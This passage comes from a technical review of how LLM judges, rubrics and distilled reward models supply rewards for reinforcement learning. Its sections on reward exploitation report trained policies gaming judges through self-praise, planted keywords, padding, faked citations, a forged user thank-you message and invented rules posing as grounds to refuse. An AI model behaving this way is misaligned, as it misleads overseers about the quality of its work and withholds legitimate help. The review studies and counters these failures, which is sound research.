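Showing the judge the reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written without the reference answer also helped, and the model that wrote them did not need to be stronger than the judge. The policy scored 32.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics and then judged with them, and 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

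Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from setting the criteria before the judge sees a response. Zhou found something similar in mathematics, where a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers if it had to write down its own answer first. But HealthBench also grades responses by rubric. A policy trained on any rubric may learn to cover many points, which raises its HealthBench score whether or not a patient would find the answer better.

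The weights had little effect on the score. Removing the importance labels raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Gunjal and colleagues also repeated the comparison with four judges on the medical questions:

| Judge | Policy's score with rubrics | Policy's score without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
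| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

They conclude that rubrics help small judges most. The smallest judge did gain most, but the 14B judge gained almost nothing, so four judges are too few to establish a trend.

### Checklists against trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics with reward models that other developers had already trained. For each of 130,000 user requests, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct several responses of varying quality, and it wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail. The same model then scored two new responses from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item. A program also checked the items that code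 could verify, such as a required keyword. The researchers labeled the response with the higher weighted average across items as the better one, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

All the pairs came from the starting policy, so this is offline training, and nobody distilled the judge into a reward model. What varied was the source of the labels:

| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
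|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| The 72B judge without checklists | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| The 72B judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the last two compare its answers with another model's on general requests. Checklists were the only source of reward that improved all five scores. The paper's title is still too strong, because the Skywork reward model did better on both general benchmarks, leading by almost nine points on AlpacaEval.

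The last two rows show the effect of checklists more clearly because they use the same judge and number of samples. Checklists added 3.4 to 8.0 points on every benchmark. Some of the gain came from the programs. Without them, the FollowBench score was 73.8, so they contributed 1.5 of the 5.0 points there.

In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the policy wrote one good translation and one with fragments of other languages mixed in. The judge gave both translations 100 without a checklist, but with one it gave the good translation 95 and the other 0.

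Again, accuracy on fixed responses poorly predicted how well the policy performed. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better response, Skywork scored 9 to 22 points higher than the checklists in three categories, yet the policy trained with it followed instructions less well. Neither reward model was trained on the 72B judge's verdicts, so the experiment can't show how much performance would be lost by distilling a rubric-guided judge. Xie and colleagues came closer to testing this when they trained a 1.7B classifier on GPT-4o's rubric verdicts.

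### One rubric, several judges

The choice of judge matters even when judges use the same rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical questions and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, and varied only the judge. They then tried rewards that combine two judges.

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 25.7% |
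| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 30.7% |
| The same, without disputed rollouts | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| The same, without disputed rollouts | 36.4% |

The best single judge improved the starting policy by 8.2 points and the worst by 3.9. Training on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores produced a policy that scored between the policies trained on each judge alone.

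The confidence weighting uses the probabilities that each judge assigns to the scores 1 to 5. From these, software computes the expected score $E$ and its variance, and gives the judge the weight

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}}.$$

Suppose one judge gives a rollout a probability of 0.9 for a score of 4 and 0.1 for 5. Then $E = 4.1$, the variance is 0.09 and the weight is 0.92. Suppose the other judge splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Then $E = 3$, the variance is 1 and the weight is 0.5. The weighted average is 3.71, compared with a plain average of 3.55. Dividing the weighted average by 5 gives a reward of 0.74.

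The second step removes rollouts on which the judges disagree too much. In the main medical runs, the limit was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The two judges in the example differ by 1.1, so the rollout stays. If they had differed by 1.3, this step would have replaced the rollout's reward with the average of the other rollouts in the group. Its GRPO advantage would then be zero, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

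Liu, Harrington and colleagues looked at disputed rollouts from later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. One rollout answered a question about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the response to say they should not, but the response argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Averaging the two scores would have given a middling reward to a response that contradicts an essential criterion.

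Dropping the rollout avoids that reward, but it also discards DeepSeek's correct lower score. This may happen often, because GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of the disputed rollouts. The judges therefore disagreed mostly because DeepSeek was stricter, and where DeepSeek is right, a low reward would teach the policy more than no reward.

How much the method helps is also uncertain. The confidence intervals on HealthBench cover the choice of test prompts but not differences between training runs. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues varied the limit for Gemini and DeepSeek, the score on 1,000 prompts jumped around:

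| Share of rollouts dropped | 0% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench score | 31.4% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 30.1% | 25.1% |

Dropping 2% of rollouts did harm and dropping 5% helped. There is no obvious reason for this, so chance differences between runs are a more likely explanation. If so, those differences are larger than the 2.5-point lead of the best pair over the best single judge. On GPQA-Diamond, with five training runs per method, the best pair scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, which is not a significant difference.

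The ranking did hold under a different evaluator. GPT-4o-mini had both graded HealthBench and served as a judge in training, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model family, grade the same responses. The best pair's policy still came first, with 35.5%, ahead of DeepSeek's with 33.2%. The policy trained by GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, which suggests that it had partly learned to produce what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

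Training with most of the judges also made responses much longer. The share of responses that reached a limit of 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off many of its responses, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 20.8%, below the untrained policy's 26.6%. A length penalty halved the length of responses from the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini and slightly raised its score.

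### Ties between rollouts

A rubric with a few yes-or-no criteria can produce only a few different rewards, so rollouts often tie. Summaries A and C would both get 1.00 under the rubric above, although the judge slightly preferred C when it scored them directly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures both ties between pairs of rollouts and ties across a whole group. If six of eight rollouts receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, but GRPO can still learn from the group. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

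The study varied how the judge works through the rubric. The table shows two of the largest changes in ties, both with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy. The last column gives the score from gpt-oss-120b on new questions, from 0 to 1.

| Training judge and subject | How the judge answers | Tied pairs | Wasted groups | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | Explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.321 |
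| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.494 |

In the first comparison, the share of wasted groups rose sixfold and the policy did equally well. Ties may therefore do less harm than the theory suggests, at least while most groups still contain some differences. (The tie rates come from one training run per setting, and the scores are averages over several.)

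The second policy did lose a little, but ties were not the only change. When the small judge checked all the criteria at once, it became more lenient, especially towards criteria in the first and middle parts of the list. The larger judge's verdicts changed much less. Checking all criteria in one call gave the better policy in only six of the 16 comparisons.

Asking for an explanation before the verdict did not help much either. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict first and explained it afterwards. The study suggests that a weak judge's poor explanation can mislead it into a worse verdict. This would explain why giving the verdict first beat giving the explanation first, but not why it also beat giving no explanation. An explanation written afterwards cannot change the verdict, so that difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

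### How policies exploit rubric rewards

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. *Rubric Dropout* measures the judge's errors by having a stronger judge from another model family check the same criteria and counting those that only the training judge marks as met.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds by having strong judges compare responses with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but preferred the policy from before training when they didn't. The gains were concentrated in criteria that only require a response to contain something. A summary of the flatmate post could meet all five criteria above and still be 300 words long, and a stronger judge applying the same rubric would also give it full marks.

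This problem appeared in early trials of the checklist study, when policies began to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers gave every checklist an extra criterion requiring a direct response without irrelevant material. Developers can add such a criterion only after they notice the trick, which is one reason to revise rubrics during training. Rubrics fixed in advance also failed to protect the distilled judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested.

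Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judge errors by introducing them deliberately. Qwen3.5-27B scored each response by its rubric, and a second copy of the model checked for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. If the feature was present, the reward rose by 0.5. The researchers could track the rubric score separately from this bonus. In six of eight runs training Qwen3-4B with GRPO, the policy learned to exploit the bonus.

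| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health advice | Words of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Following instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
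| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The benchmark for health advice is HealthBench, on which the starting policy scored 42.8, and the benchmark for instructions is IFBench, on which it scored 31.7. The odds ratio is the odds that a good response contained the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did, over the first 60 steps. For example, if half of the good responses and a third of the poor ones contain it, the odds are 1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 2.

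Exploitation tended to begin sooner when the feature was more common in good responses, probably because ordinary training then makes the feature more frequent, so the policy receives the bonus more often. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy first exploits the trick that earns it the most undeserved rewards. In the two runs without exploitation, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to find. Self-praise appeared last in both tasks but did the most damage, so a long period without visible exploitation does not prove that the judge is safe.

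General benchmarks can fail to show the damage from reward exploitation. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares responses, the policy that had learned self-praise from the instruction task scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Comparing early rollouts with late ones worked better. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that makes this comparison without seeing how the reward was composed. Its estimate of when exploitation began was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and off by 82 steps in the other.

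These bonuses were large, since half a point is half the range of a rubric reward between 0 and 1. The experiment shows how a policy finds a flaw in the judge, but not how often real judges have flaws this serious.

### Judges that learn to reason before scoring

The judges so far were general models with no extra training. Other developers train the judge to write out its reasoning before scoring. DeepSeek-GRM, a 2025 model, writes a set of principles for each request, similar to a rubric, then critiques the responses against them and gives scores. J1, a training method that Meta researchers published the same year, creates judging tasks with known answers and uses reinforcement learning to reward the judge for correct verdicts.

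Researchers tested most such judges mainly on benchmark accuracy. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues also used a J1 judge to train policies. They sampled 16 responses from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they planned to train, for each of a set of hard mathematics problems, and gpt-oss-120b labeled each response correct or incorrect. They then trained Qwen3-32B as the judge with GRPO on 18,774 of these examples, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. The trained judge scored the policy's rollouts without seeing the correct answers. The researchers call this an "LM-as-RM", a language model as a reward model.

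The finished judge reads instructions and reasons in writing, as a prompted judge does, but it is a distilled generative judge because it learned its verdicts from a stronger model's labels. DeepSeek-GRM is also a trained judge, although it learned from preference labels rather than from one stronger judge's verdicts. The rubric-guided judges of Gunjal and colleagues count as prompted judges because nobody trained them to judge. Their rubrics carry knowledge from another model, but a developer can read and edit a rubric, unlike the parameters of a distilled judge.

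Whitehouse and colleagues compared the trained judge with several other rewards. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions and, where reported, the judge's accuracy on a separate balanced set of correct and incorrect responses.

| Source of reward | Judge's accuracy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | – | 35.2% |
| Best of three reward models with a numerical output | – | 36.1% |
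| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 56.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained as a judge | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | – | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's own responses | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's responses | – | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's responses | – | 40.4% |

Using the trained 32B judge as the reward produced a better policy than using gpt-oss-120b, which had labeled the judge's training data. This result goes against the comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, in which querying a judge directly beat distilling it. The distilled models in those comparisons were reward models that output only a number, whereas this judge has 32 billion parameters and reasons before it answers.

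The lead of 2.1 points is small, however. Each competition has only about 30 problems, and the trained judge's policy was ahead on three of the five, level on one and behind on one. The trained judge may also have learned from labels that were more accurate than the prompted judge's verdicts. The training problems came with reference answers, which gpt-oss-120b may have used when it wrote the labels but did not have when it served as the prompted judge during policy training.

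The last two rows give clearer evidence about distillation. Judges trained on another model's responses produced worse policies than the same 32B model without training. Both judges had improved on new responses from the model whose responses they were trained on, but not on Qwen3-1.7B's responses. The theory of a fixed reward model predicts this problem. Sampling the examples from the starting policy avoids it only at first, because Whitehouse and colleagues did not retrain the judge as the policy changed.

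Higher judge accuracy on fixed responses again improved the policy only a little. Training the 32B judge raised its accuracy by 11 points but the policy's by only 1.5. Giving another version of the judge the reference answers raised its accuracy to 92.4%, but its policy scored 43.2%, about the same as without them. The untrained 1.7B judge was right only 56.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and still improved the policy by 3.6 points.

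For open-ended requests, Whitehouse and colleagues tested only prompted judges. Qwen3-1.7B compared its own rollouts in pairs and learned from the resulting scores. It won 49.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 47.2% for a policy trained with a leading Skywork reward model. On creative writing in Arena-Hard, it won 14.7% against 8.4%. A policy trained with a second numerical reward model did slightly better on creative writing (15.8%) but worse elsewhere. Nobody had trained a judge on labels for these tasks, so the evidence that the distilled judge outperforms its teacher comes only from mathematics.

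## Trials of changing the objective by rewriting the judge's prompt

A common argument for prompted judges is that their objective is easy to change. If developers want shorter answers or a warmer tone, they only have to rewrite the judge's instructions, whereas with a distilled reward model they would have to collect new labels and train it again. Guo and colleagues make this case for their online method, noting that people's expectations vary between regions and change over time.

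Editing the prompt saves only part of the work, because the policy still has to learn the new objective. Guo and colleagues saw visible changes in a policy's behavior after about 2,000 training steps, or roughly 256,000 samples, and the judge had to assess every sample. The edit also has to change the judge's verdicts as intended, and training on those verdicts has to produce the intended change in the policy. There is much more evidence about the effect of edits on verdicts than about their effect on policies.

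### Asking for shorter answers

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained three policies for helpful dialogue with online DPO and changed only the judge's instructions. In the original prompt, they asked PaLM 2 Large for the more helpful and honest response. In the second, they added that the shorter response should win when the two were of similar quality. In the third, they asked for the most helpful, honest and shortest response in every comparison.

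| Judge's instructions | Average response length | Quality rated by people, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |
| None (the starting policy) | – | 3.19 |

The policies' responses did become shorter, and a stronger instruction shortened them more. But the "very short" policy lost 0.82 of the 0.89 points that training for helpfulness had added. Gemini Pro also judged the shorter responses much less helpful, though still more helpful than the starting policy's.

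The 0.36 drop in rating under the milder instruction is harder to explain, because a rule that only breaks ties should barely reduce quality. The judge may have treated the rule as a general preference for short answers. In the flatmate example, Summary A has 23 words and Summary B has 11. A judge that follows the rule still picks A, because B leaves out almost everything, but a judge that overapplies it might pick B. Alternatively, the raters may have liked longer answers. Guo and colleagues don't report how the judge's verdicts changed, so we can't tell these explanations apart from the results.

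Length is also an easy objective, since anyone can count the words in a response. Guo and colleagues expect the method to work for qualities such as impartiality but did not test any. They also did not train a reward model on labels collected with the new instructions, so the experiment shows that editing the prompt works but not that it works better than relabeling.

### Rubrics rewritten at every training step

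Developers can also revise the instructions while the policy trains. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DR Tulu* for an 8-billion-parameter model that answers research questions by searching the web and writing a report with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports against them.

For most questions, GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from search results, and this rubric applied throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read all the policy's responses to a question, together with the current rubric, and added new criteria. Positive criteria rewarded something useful in a response that the rubric did not yet cover. Negative criteria penalized bad habits, including exploits such as copying passages word for word from a source to make the citations look accurate.

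The list would soon become too long, so software keeps only the added criteria that best separate the current responses, as measured by the standard deviation of their scores. The judge gives each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, and if they score 1, 0, 0 and 0, it is 0.43. If all four get the same score, it is zero, and the software drops the criterion because GRPO can't learn from it.

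Without the added criteria, the policy's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. The full training run raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the revisions probably account for a modest part of the gain. The starting rubric also mattered in a separate 500-step test with fixed rubrics. The average began at 54.7 and reached 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written from the model's own knowledge and 56.7 with rubrics based on search results.

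A strong model was not essential. The policy scored 58.3 after 1,000 steps when Qwen3-8B, its own starting model, wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, and 59.6 with the GPT models.

These revisions refined one objective rather than replacing it. Shao and colleagues don't report how much the negative criteria contributed on their own. A reward model that outputs one overall score could not take in new criteria at every step. Xie and colleagues' classifier could in principle, because it takes each criterion as part of its input, but they used it only with rubrics written before training.

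### Expert comments as instructions

The judge's instructions can also come from an expert's comments on the policy's work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tested this with a stronger model as the expert. It trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, using the setup described earlier. It also trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In both cases, the judge was a second copy of the policy's starting model.

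The researchers had the expert model write the judge's instructions. They gave it ten responses with its own comments and the judge's, and it wrote a rubric meant to bring the judge's scores closer to its own. For stories, they generated 20 prompts this way and used the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. After every 50 training steps, they had the expert score a small sample of new stories, and they rewrote the rubrics if the expert's scores had clearly fallen.

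The table shows how far each method closed the gap between the starting policy and a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. The gap was 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans.

| How the judge learned the expert's standard | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading prompt, unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on expert comments, revised during training | Up to 35% | About 35% |
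| Repeated fine-tuning on the expert's full evaluations | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

For stories, the rubrics improved the result from about 3 points to 14. This took around 3,000 expert evaluations, most of them to choose between prompts and check for exploitation. Fine-tuning needed more, with the smallest version taking 3,000 evaluations at the start and 1,500 in each later round. That version closed about 80% of the gap.

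Almost all the benefit of the rubrics came early. When the researchers wrote new rubrics after 350 steps, the judge generally agreed less with the expert than it had at the start, and further training brought little improvement. They conclude that prompt changes become less effective once a policy has been optimized against the judge. For Haiku, the rubrics did no better than the original prompt. A more capable judge may need less explanation, though the study ran each method only once or twice.

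Retraining the judge therefore worked better than rewriting its prompt, but only when the judge learned from written evaluations. The researchers also trained a reward model that outputs a number on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in the largest fine-tuning run. Each round of new labels restored its agreement with the expert, but each time the policy began exploiting it within 200 steps.

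This experiment measures how well instructions can make up for a weak judge, because the expert's standard never changed. Developers who can afford to query the expert on every rollout would not need the weak judge and could edit the expert's prompt instead.

### Reward models that read their instructions

A distilled reward model can serve more than one objective. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a numerical reward model that reads a list of written principles along with the prompt and the response. Developers can change the objective by editing the principles, without retraining the model.

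To produce the training labels, a language model compared two responses under each principle separately. Each training example then combined a random selection of principles, some of them reversed, and its label followed whichever principle gave the strongest preference. For example, if "be concise" favors Summary B by 2.0, measured as a difference in log probabilities, and "include the key facts" favors Summary A by 1.2, the label is B. If "be concise" is reversed, the label becomes A. The reward model therefore has to use the principles to predict the labels.

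In one test, Sun and colleagues tried to mislead the reward model by adding a sentence of self-praise to responses. The model chose the better response in only 17.3% of pairs when given principles about helpfulness. Its accuracy rose to 89.8% with principles that penalized responses for commenting on themselves. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%.

The trained policies changed much less. Starting from LLaMA-2-70b, Sun and colleagues trained a policy with each of three sets of principles and gave them all a multiple-choice test:

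| Principles given to the reward model | Helpful | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 90% | 91% | 77% |
| Helpful | 92% | 88% | 77% |
| Harmless | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Honest | 92% | 91% | 80% |

Each set of principles raised its target score, but only by 2 or 3 points, and the harmlessness principles lowered helpfulness by 4 points. Training lasted only 20 to 50 steps, so longer runs might have produced larger changes. Differences this small could also be partly due to chance.

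In a newer version, *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had four strong language models rank responses according to 150 principles, kept the rankings on which most of the models agreed, and used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to reproduce them. The result is a distilled generative judge that takes its objective from the prompt. On 50 principles absent from its training data, it ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached only 62.3%, below the model's score before training, so imitating verdicts was not enough to teach it to follow new principles.

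The benchmark somewhat overstates how well the judge follows principles. An older numerical reward model, not trained to follow principles, scored 71.4%. Generally better responses probably often win under a specific principle too. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four models that produced the reference rankings, though people checked them.

Yu and colleagues then used this judge to train a policy on 2,000 prompts with one new principle, that the policy should refuse harmful requests gently and suggest alternatives, without refusing safe requests. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, and more of its refusals of harmful ones offered constructive alternatives. GPT-4.1 preferred its general answers to those of a policy trained with a Skywork reward model. This is evidence that the policy itself changed, and in a subtler way than by writing shorter answers. But the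 Skywork model had never received labels for the new principle, so the comparison doesn't show what relabeling would have achieved.

Relabeling can be cheap. Xie and colleagues spent about $2.43 on GPT-4o labels for the classifier they used as a reward. With a reward model this small, developers may care more about the delay and the extra training stage than about the price of new labels.

### When the wording changes more than intended

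A prompt is also easy to edit badly. Yu and colleagues tested different principles on pairs in which one response was correct but plain and the other was wrong but detailed. Asking for responses that are "accurate and detailed" worked worse than saying only that good responses are preferred, because the two goals conflicted and the principle gave neither priority. A principle that put correctness first, and used detail only to choose between correct responses, worked much better. In a related test, the judge was right on 81.6% of pairs when the principle put accuracy ahead of length.

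Judges also react to prompt changes that aren't meant to alter the objective. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two sets of instructions that differed only in wording. It compared the resulting disagreement with how often each judge disagreed with itself when the same prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the study's threshold for a meaningful effect. Larger models within a family were not reliably more stable. In a test with only ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an equivalent prompt could reverse the majority verdict over 20 attempts.

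The comparison with identical judge prompts is necessary because a judge's verdicts vary even when its prompt stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of its instructions, at the setting that should minimize randomness. Repeating the default version changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, though the overall score moved by only about one point. Another version, which asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, raised the share of changed outcomes by 28.2 percentage points over repetition, while the overall score fell by 4.09 points. A developer who checked only the overall score after an edit could therefore miss most of its effect on individual verdicts.

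None of these three studies trained a policy. Random changes in verdicts, and shifts that affect every response equally, should do little harm in training. A new wording that consistently favors one kind of response is more dangerous, because training would then optimize for a preference the developers didn't intend. Before training, developers can run the old and new prompts twice each on the same rollouts. If repeating a prompt changes 21% of verdicts and switching prompts changes 22%, the edit probably had no effect. If switching changes 50%, they should read the verdicts that changed.

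### Edits made after an exploit appears

Developers often edit a judge's prompt because the policy has started to exploit the judge, and sometimes this works. In early runs by Guo and colleagues, the policy learned to write the user's next message, in which the user thanked it for its help. They added a sentence telling the judge to count such responses as unhelpful, and the behavior stopped. Sun and colleagues found three exploits in preliminary runs: vague advice in place of a solution, self-praise, and unnecessary extra teaching. They wrote a principle against each and describe the results as markedly effective, but give no figures for how often the trained policy still used these exploits.

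A judge can easily detect a fake thank-you message or self-praise once its instructions mention them. But the invented rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b looked like legitimate reasons to refuse, and Liu, Yu and colleagues could not stop that exploit by rewriting the prompt. The successful fixes came after preliminary experiments, so they are better evidence that a prompt can prevent an exploit than that it can remove one a policy already uses.

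Under GRPO, removing an established exploit is harder than preventing one. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt use the same trick, and the edited instructions cut each reward from 0.9 to 0.2. Every advantage is still zero because the rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from the lower reward. If one response avoids the trick and scores 0.9, it gets an advantage of about 2.5, and the policy can start to unlearn the trick. The selection rule in *DR Tulu* has the same limitation, because it drops a negative criterion when every response violates it.

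Restarting from an earlier version of the policy brings back responses without the trick. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* reports that exploitation was difficult to reverse once it had occurred. But when the researchers restarted the story writer from the beginning with a judge from the second or third round of fine-tuning, it closed the whole gap to the expert-trained policy. It did not close the whole gap with the first-round judge, which had seen only the original policy's stories. The paper reports no such restart with a judge whose prompt had been rewritten.

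## Measured costs and designs that combine a reward model with a judge

The number of judge calls depends on the size of the training run. If developers train a policy for 500 steps, with 256 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, a pointwise judge has to score 500 × 256 × 8 = 1,024,000 rollouts. To train a distilled reward model, developers might instead collect 50,000 labels once.

| Source of reward | Judge calls for one run | Judge calls for ten runs with the same objective |
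|---|---|---|
| Distilled reward model, 50,000 labels | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Prompted judge, one score per rollout | 1,024,000 | 10,240,000 |
| Prompted judge, all 28 pairs in each group | 3,584,000 | 35,840,000 |
| Prompted judge, eight criteria checked separately | 8,192,000 | 81,920,000 |

The distilled reward model also has to score all 1,024,000 rollouts, but it scores each one in a single forward pass without generating text, and it may be much smaller than the judge.

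A pointwise judge makes 2,048 calls per step, so it matches the 50,000 calls used for labeling after about 24 steps. Querying the judge may be cheaper for a short trial of a new objective. Over the full run, it takes about 20 times as many calls as labeling, and over ten runs that reuse the same labels, about 200 times as many. If each of the ten runs has a different objective, each needs its own set of labels, so the ratio returns to 20. If developers also collect 50,000 fresh labels four times per run to limit staleness, the ratio falls to about 5.

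### The price of a call

The length of the judge's reasoning can affect the cost more than the number of calls does. The table uses invented prices of $0.20 per million tokens read and $0.80 per million written, and assumes that each call reads 1,000 tokens.

| What the judge writes | Scoring every rollout in one run | 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One token | $206 | $10 |
| 1,000 tokens | $1,024 | $50 |
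| 32,000 tokens | $26,419 | $1,290 |

Labeling data to train a reward model, with 32,000 tokens of reasoning per label, costs only about a quarter more than having a judge score every rollout with 1,000 tokens. Developers who distill can therefore afford much longer reasoning for each judgment, although the reward model may not retain the benefit.

Real judges differ widely in price too. In *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of the hardest cases correctly and cost about $100 to run once on the full test set. The best judge under $3 got 57.0% of the hardest cases right. On the full set, a judge 42 times cheaper scored only about 3 points lower, so a strong judge is worth its price mainly on hard cases. *OSReward* describes even the cheaper judge's price as too high for the millions of calls in a training run, and it trains an open reward model instead.

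Programs can also make labels cheaper. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) used them instead of GPT-4 to label 20,000 pairs, at roughly one fiftieth of the API cost. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored about 4 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's. But the saving hardly changes the budget when 50,000 labels cost only $50 to begin with.

### Why judge time overstates the delay

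*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) reports that a training step with a rubric-guided judge took about 115 seconds, of which generating the rollouts took about 40, judging them 60 and updating the policy 15. Each step had 64 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and an average of 11.5 criteria, which makes 5,888 judge calls.

The judge can start scoring rollouts before the policy has finished generating all of them. If judging overlapped completely with generation, the step would take 60 + 15 = 75 seconds. With a judge that needs only 18 seconds, the step would take 40 + 15 = 55 seconds, and judging would add no delay.

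In practice, some delay remains. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared judges with a reward computed by simple rules. (The first two times below follow from the published percentages.)

| Source of reward | Time per step | Added by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 313 s | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after all rollouts finish | 563 s | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, overlapping with generation | 449 s | 43.5% |
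| Qwen3-30B-A3B, overlapping with generation | 337 s | 7.7% |

Judge time also overstated the delay for Xie and colleagues, whose 10.7-fold saving shortened the whole run by only about a fifth.

Computing rewards during generation can slow training if developers reserve GPUs for the judge, because those GPUs sit idle when there is nothing to score. In *StageBreaker* (2026), which trains models on video, this arrangement slowed training by 20–29%. *RollPacker* (2025) instead runs the judge and the policy on the same GPUs, and keeps part of the judge's weights in ordinary memory to free GPU memory. Computing rewards during generation gave speedups of 1.18 to 1.48 times on three models.

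For agents that operate computers, the main drawback of a judge can still be the wait for its verdicts. In *SeekJudge* (2026), this wait took up most of the time not spent running the agent or its environment. Revising rubrics during training adds another delay. In *AMARIS* (2026), making the policy wait for each revision nearly doubled the training time and improved results only marginally. Analyzing every rollout to revise the rubrics used 2.32 million tokens per step.

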